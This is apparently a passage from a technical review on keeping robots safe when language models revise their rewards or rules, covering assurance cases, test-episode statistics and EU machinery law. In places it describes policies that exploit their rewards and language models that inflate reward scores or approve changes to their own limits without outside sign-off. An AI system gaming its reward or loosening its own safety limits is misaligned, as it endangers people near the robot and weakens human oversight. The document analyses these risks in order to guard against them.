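On 150 new combinations of task and scene, the system selected only 37 per cent of the rules that applied, compared with 24 per cent for a search for rules with similar wording. It found exactly the right set in 4 cases. The Inspector can catch some omissions. Its best version made the correct pass-or-fail decision on 97.7 per cent of 390 test plans.

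Wu and colleagues state that the system does not replace collision avoidance, motion-level safety control or formal verification. Written rules can cover hazards that nobody has turned into equations, but the robot still needs separate limits on speed and force.

### Who may change the limits

Wu and colleagues also let the system change its rules during deployment. When the Inspector rejects a plan, it proposes a corrected plan and a complete set of rules for the scene. GPT-5.5 reviews the proposal. If it approves, the system adds any new rules to the library and trains both the rule selector and the Inspector on the correction. After three failed inspections, the robot asks a person for help.

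GPT-5.5 plans the robot's actions and approves changes to the rules that restrict them, so it may miss the same hazard in both roles. The Inspector uses a different model, which reduces this risk, but nobody outside the system has to approve a new rule.

The researchers tested the process on five successive groups of ten scenes. People judged the final plan both safe and complete in 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5 scenes respectively. The last group had only two more successes than the first, so the experiment gives little evidence that the updates made the robot safer. Some of the failures may have been incomplete tasks rather than dangerous plans.

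Updates only add rules to the library, but they can still weaken old ones. When the Inspector marks a selected rule as unnecessary, the rule selector learns to choose that rule less often in similar scenes. A mistaken approval can therefore reduce the use of a rule that is still needed, and a team that checks only the text of the library would miss the change.

Wang and colleagues' driving system has a different weakness, because its language model defines the safe region. If the model misreads an instruction and allows the car to drift further from the centre of its lane, the certificate guarantees only that the car stays within this wider region. The car can then hit something at the roadside even if all the mathematics is correct.

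ENPIRE gives a language model the least opportunity to weaken the limits, because people help to set them and then freeze them. But frozen limits, like a frozen cost function, miss any hazard that people overlooked. A reasonable compromise would let software add restrictions within ranges that people have already tested, but require a person to approve any change that loosens a limit or makes a rule apply less often. The evidence for that approval would go into the robot's assurance case.

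Even a stricter limit can cause harm if it takes effect at the wrong time. Suppose the fetching arm is 0.3 metres from a person when software raises the minimum distance from 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The margin drops to −0.1 metres, and the barrier immediately requires the arm to retreat at 0.2 metres per second. If the person is taking a hot drink from the gripper, the sudden movement could spill it. As with a new reward, the robot should move clear of the person and stop before the change takes effect.

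## Deciding whether a revised reward may be used

Even with fixed limits, someone has to decide whether a newly trained policy may work near people. Engineers justify the decision with an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the scratching robot, the main claim might be that contact force exceeds 30 newtons in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes. The evidence for that claim comes from tests of one policy, and revising the reward replaces that policy with another.

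### Why evidence for the old policy lapses

A small edit to a reward can change behaviour a great deal. In the earlier choice between a fast and a slow motion, a penalty of 110 points per contact makes the slow motion worth 7.89 points on average and the fast one 7.80. If a revision lowers the penalty by 9 per cent, to 100, the values become 7.90 and 8.00. The best policy then switches to the fast motion, and excessive contacts become 20 times as common.

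A large edit can also leave the same policy best, even if it alters every score, as multiplying the whole reward by 10, penalty included, does. A reviewer therefore cannot judge the risk of a revision from the size of the edit.

Parts of the assurance case that never depended on the policy can survive.

| Evidence | After the reward changes |
| --- | --- |
| A separate controller cuts the motors at the force limit | Still holds, unless the new policy uses a different tool or load |
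| The simulator's contact forces match readings from a dummy arm | Holds only for the speeds, forces and contact points in the original tests |
| Violation rate over thousands of simulated episodes | Lapses |
| Results of the hardware trial | Lapses |

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a framework for grading how far people can trust robots, in which the amount of retesting depends on the change. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. Changes to core behaviour or exposure to hazards may need a new evaluation of the whole system. A retrained policy belongs in this second group even if only one coefficient changed. Renaming a variable in the reward code is a minor change if the program returns the same numbers and nobody retrains the robot.

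### Seven steps from revision to use

Wu and colleagues designed RHyVE to separate generating a reward from verifying and deploying it. The procedure below keeps that separation and adds safety evidence.

| Step | What it can catch | What passes through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Record the change | Edits to parts that should stay frozen, such as the cost function | A harmful edit with a complete record |
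| 2. Compare the old and new rewards on stored trajectories | Reversed signs, wrong units, missing force terms | Behaviour that no recording contains |
| 3. Retrain | A reward the robot cannot learn from, or one that works only with a lucky seed | Dangerous behaviour that scores well |
| 4. Test under perturbed dynamics | A policy that is safe only at one friction or motor delay | Errors common to every version of the simulator |
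| 5. Trial on hardware at reduced energy | Wrong contact physics and unexpected movements | Rare violations, and those that occur only at full speed |
| 6. Approve or roll back | Weak evidence and hazards that nobody had written down | Anything that both the tests and the reviewer miss |
| 7. Monitor | Wear, drift and new conditions of use | Harm that happens before anyone reacts |

The record in step 1 should contain both reward programs, the prompt and feedback that led to the revision, the versions of the language model and simulator, and any earlier policy the new one inherits from. Software can compare the frozen files with their approved versions and stop the process if one has changed. The record should also include the exact test for success. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot episodes in which about a quarter involved a success condition that the instruction omitted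 or contradicted.

Running the new program in a sandbox is a sensible part of this step. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a sandbox that gives generated rewards access only to basic functions such as absolute value, minimum and maximum. This limits what the code can do to the computer, but a reward that uses only those functions can still make the robot press harder.

### Comparing two rewards before training

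In step 2, the team scores the same recordings under the old and new rewards. The totals are not comparable, because a revision can raise every score just by enlarging the coefficients. *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025) warns that a language model judged on the size of its rewards may do this, so its method gives the model measures of task performance instead. The team should look for pairs of recordings whose ranking has reversed, starting with pairs in which the rougher attempt now scores higher.

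The choice of recordings affects whether the team notices a problem. When the penalty in the example falls from 110 to 100, the average score of the slow recordings rises from 7.89 to 7.90, too little for anyone to notice. Recordings of the fast motion would reveal the problem, because their average score rises above that of the slow recordings. The team should therefore keep recordings from the policies it rejected, especially those showing violent motion.

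Even a good set of recordings can't replace training a policy on the reward. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review not yet peer-reviewed, points out that a reward can track the designer's goal on ordinary behaviour and stop tracking it once a policy optimises the reward. The review distinguishes five levels of evidence: the reward has the right format, it runs, it expresses the intended task, the policy trained on it behaves well, and its structure supports some guarantee. A sandbox provides evidence for the first two and stored recordings for the third, but the fourth requires a trained policy.

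Approval should apply to one saved policy file, because training again on the same reward with a different random seed produces a policy that nobody has tested. If one of five training runs produces violent behaviour, the team should treat the reward as unreliable, even if it intends to use a policy from one of the other four.

### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose the true chance of a violation is $p$ per episode. The chance of seeing none in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95 per cent confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 10,000, the team needs enough clean episodes that a policy at the limit would pass no more than 5 per cent of the time:

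$$(1-0.0001)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 29{,}956$$

The figure of about 30,000 applies to one policy that the team chose before the test. If the team tests 40 candidates and may use any that passes, each unsafe candidate has its own chance of passing by luck. The *Bonferroni correction* accounts for this by dividing the permitted 5 per cent error by the number of candidates, leaving 0.125 per cent for each.

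| Test plan | Clean episodes per policy | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One policy, chosen in advance | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Two policies, the second held in reserve | 36,900 | Up to 73,800 |
| Five policies, all intended for use | 46,000 | 230,000 |
| 40 candidates, any of which may be chosen | 67,000 | 2.7 million |

The episodes must be fresh, meaning the search did not use them to choose or revise the reward. Picking a winner from the search results and then testing only that policy on 30,000 new episodes needs far fewer episodes. If that policy fails, testing the runner-up in the same way gives the team a second chance to pass by luck, so the team should plan for the second test from the start, as in the second row.

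The same problem builds up over a robot's life. If a team tests 20 revisions separately at 95 per cent confidence, and every policy is exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent error allowance across all 20 tests would increase each test to about 60,000 episodes.

A strict test also rejects some good policies. A policy with a true violation rate of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the permitted rate, would still have at least one violation in 30,000 episodes about 26 per cent of the time. The team can permit one violation if it runs about 47,400 episodes, but it must decide this beforehand, because extending a test only after a violation gives the policy an extra chance to pass.

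The calculation assumes that the check detects every violation. If the check misses half, the team needs twice as many clean episodes. The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. Suppose a simulator runs 100 episodes with each of 300 virtual patients. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the patient, those 30,000 episodes amount to about 300 tests and support a limit of only 1 in 100.

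All of this concerns the violation rate in the simulator. Suppose real skin catches on the tool in 1 of every 500 episodes and causes excessive force, but the simulator does not model this contact. A million simulated episodes would not reveal the problem, and there is a 55 per cent chance that it would not occur in a hardware trial of 300 episodes.

Testing the claim directly would take 30,000 episodes on hardware. At 40 seconds each, including the reset, one robot would need 14 days without a break, and eight robots would need just under two. That is feasible with dummy arms, but the result would apply only to dummy arms. Because such evidence is hard to gather, Li and colleagues want researchers to report five things they often leave out: the resources an evaluation takes, how much results vary, what the agent can observe about its judge, how often the judge is wrong, and how well simulation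 predicts reality.

### From the first hardware trial to daily use

Running the robot slowly makes the first trial safer. At a quarter of normal speed, a moving arm has one-sixteenth of the kinetic energy. If the surface behaves like a spring, the peak force of an impact is proportional to speed, so it falls to a quarter:

$$F_{\text{peak}} = v\sqrt{mk}$$

Here $m$ is the effective moving mass and $k$ is the stiffness of the contact. If the impact on a dummy arm is 12 newtons at quarter speed, the predicted impact at full speed is therefore about 48 newtons, and the team can reject the policy without running it that fast. The prediction does not cover steady pressing, because the motors can push just as hard when the robot is moving slowly. A policy may also behave differently at speeds not used in training. The team should raise the speed in stages and treat each stage as a new test.

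The person who approves the policy should not be the one who ran the search, and should see the failures as well as the average results. The approval should name the saved policy, the filter settings, the permitted tasks and the conditions under which the approval ends. Rolling back means restoring the previous policy and the settings under which it passed. If the care home has since fitted a heavier tool, the old evidence for that policy no longer applies.

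*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists many changes that can invalidate a safety claim without any obvious failure, including new firmware, a recalibrated sensor, a different payload and new users. It recommends a cycle of validating, deploying, monitoring, diagnosing, restricting or updating, and validating again.

Counting violations is a slow way to monitor a robot. If the violation rate rises from 1 in 10,000 episodes to 1 in 1,000 and the robot completes 50 episodes a day, the first violation comes after 20 days on average. The team would need 60 days for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. Rising peak forces and more frequent filter corrections can give a much earlier warning, and the team should decide in advance at what level of either it will stop the robot.

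### Four ways to keep some flexibility

The full procedure takes time, and Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue for avoiding delays in *The End of Reward Engineering*. They contend that hand-written numerical rewards are becoming obsolete. When a robot starts exploiting its reward, a person may need days or weeks to diagnose the problem, change the reward and retrain, whereas a language model could adapt the objective as behaviour changes. Their article is a position paper, and its main experiments are still proposals. They also acknowledge that a mistaken reward could have severe consequences in a physical system, and recommend safe templates, extensive simulation and human approval where safety is critical.

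| Approach | Who proposes or uses it | Guarantee that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revise only before release | DrEureka trains and selects policies in this way | The test results, for the released policy under the tested conditions |
| Revise within a pre-approved range | Language to Rewards fixes the form of each term, and Su and colleagues recommend safe templates | The test results, for settings that the team tested |
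| Revise freely behind a fixed filter | Du and Chan recommend a filter for every output of a language model | The filter's limits, while its assumptions hold |
| Have a person approve each change | Su and colleagues recommend this for safety-critical uses | None beyond the evidence the person sees |

*Revising the reward only before release* gives the team one policy to test, and the evidence still applies to the robot in use. But the robot cannot adapt to a new patient or a worn joint, and a fault that appears after release stays until the next version is ready. Staff may work around a robot that does its job badly, which creates other risks.

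*A pre-approved range* allows quick changes that the team has already considered. The *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design* review notes that an interface like that of Language to Rewards gives up some expressive power in return for a clearer trust boundary. The weakness is what happens between the tested points. Du and Chan give a useful condition for cases in which a language model sets the parameters of a controller directly. If the model's error in the parameters is $\delta$ and the controller responds smoothly to them, the resulting error in the command is at most

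$$\|\Delta u\| \le L\,\|\delta\|$$

where $L$ measures how sensitive the controller is. Their argument that the whole system then stays stable is, in their words, "a design template, not a theorem".

No such bound applies in general when the parameters affect behaviour through training or planning. In the scratching example, the best policy switches abruptly at a penalty of about 105. A team that tested penalties of 110 and 200 could approve every penalty between them, but extending the range down to 100 would allow the fast motion.

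The team could avoid this problem by training five policies in advance, for example with different speeds and pressures, and testing each on 46,000 episodes. The language model would then choose among the saved policies without retraining. It could still choose poorly for a particular patient, and switching policies in the middle of a movement would need a separate test.

*Free revision behind a filter* allows the most adaptation, and the team can verify the filter once instead of testing every policy for the same limit. The filter can replace those tests only for the hazards it covers, and only while its assumptions hold. For revisions during training, Bahrpeyma says it is unresolved how the speed of reward changes relates to the learner's stability.

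Requiring human approval makes a named person responsible, and that person can catch a hazard that no one thought to measure. But a reviewer who reads only the code cannot see the policy that training will produce. Frequent revisions make the task harder. If 10 of 200 revisions are dangerous, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of such revisions will still miss one on average, and a hurried reviewer would probably miss more.

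### Standards that assume a known application

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, received a major revision in 2025. Part 1 is for companies that make robots, and Part 2 is for those that build them into a working application. Part 2 now incorporates the ISO/TS 15066 material on people and robots working together, including the contact limits that the simulated scratching policy exceeded.

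This approach works best when the task, tool, workspace and likely contacts are known. An engineer can measure the force where the robot is expected to touch someone and compare it with the limit for that part of the body. With a retrained policy, the robot may touch a different place or arrive faster, which the old measurements wouldn't cover. The standard doesn't prohibit changes, but the engineer has to reassess the risks when the application changes. Personal care robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482.

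Guidance on machine learning deals with change more directly. In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building an assurance case for a learned component. It has six stages, from defining the safety requirements to deployment, and developers may have to return to earlier stages when they learn something new. AMLAS therefore allows for planned revisions, but developers are expected to produce new evidence for each resulting model. The method is intended mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so a team using reinforcement learning has to add its own evidence about the reward, the simulator and exploration.

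### What European law allows

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, a date that a Northern Ireland Assembly document confirmed after this summer's amendments. According to its recitals, which explain the purpose of the rules, the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover software updates foreseen at the time of sale and risks from an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. A pre-approved range of rewards fits this well, because the manufacturer can describe and test the range before selling the robot. If the manufacturer says only that a language model will improve the reward, an assessor has very little to examine.

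An unplanned change may count as a *substantial modification*, in which case the person who made it must carry out a new conformity assessment. Under the consolidated text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), a change qualifies only if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

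Suppose a care home lets a language model revise a robot's reward, which the manufacturer had not planned for, and the robot starts pressing harder. If the existing force limiter can still control the added risk, the revision probably does not meet the legal definition. If the robot needs a new protective device and changes to its safety controls, the care home could become responsible for the new assessment. The robot presses harder in both cases, so a team should not use the legal threshold to decide when to retest.

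The regulation treats *self-evolving behaviour* more strictly. *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary by the European Parliament, lists six categories of machinery that must have a third-party assessment. Two cover machine learning systems that ensure safety functions and have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, adds that machinery with self-evolving behaviour must stay within defined limits however its behaviour develops.

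The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". The term seems to cover a policy that keeps learning while the robot works, but it is less clear whether it covers one that changes only when engineers retrain, test and install it. It also matters which component performs the safety function. The regulation defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A learned scratching policy may fall outside the two categories if a fixed limiter controls the force. A learned backup policy like RECREG's is much more likely to fall within them because its purpose is to prevent violations. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep safety limits out of components that learn.

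The regulation would not apply to most of the robots in published experiments, because it exempts machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. It would be hard to claim this exemption for a robot being tested in a care home.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies the full high-risk rules directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent AI-specific requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers of high-risk systems can use those written for the AI Act to help show that they comply.

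Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises this arrangement for leaving machinery without AI-specific legal safeguards for two years, and objects that voluntary standards cannot replace legal duties. The objection about timing is weaker than it looks. The same law postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other regulated products until 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had to wait until then even if it had stayed under the Act. The larger risks are that the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker requirements. A manufacturer planning a robot with revisable rewards cannot yet know what those requirements will be.
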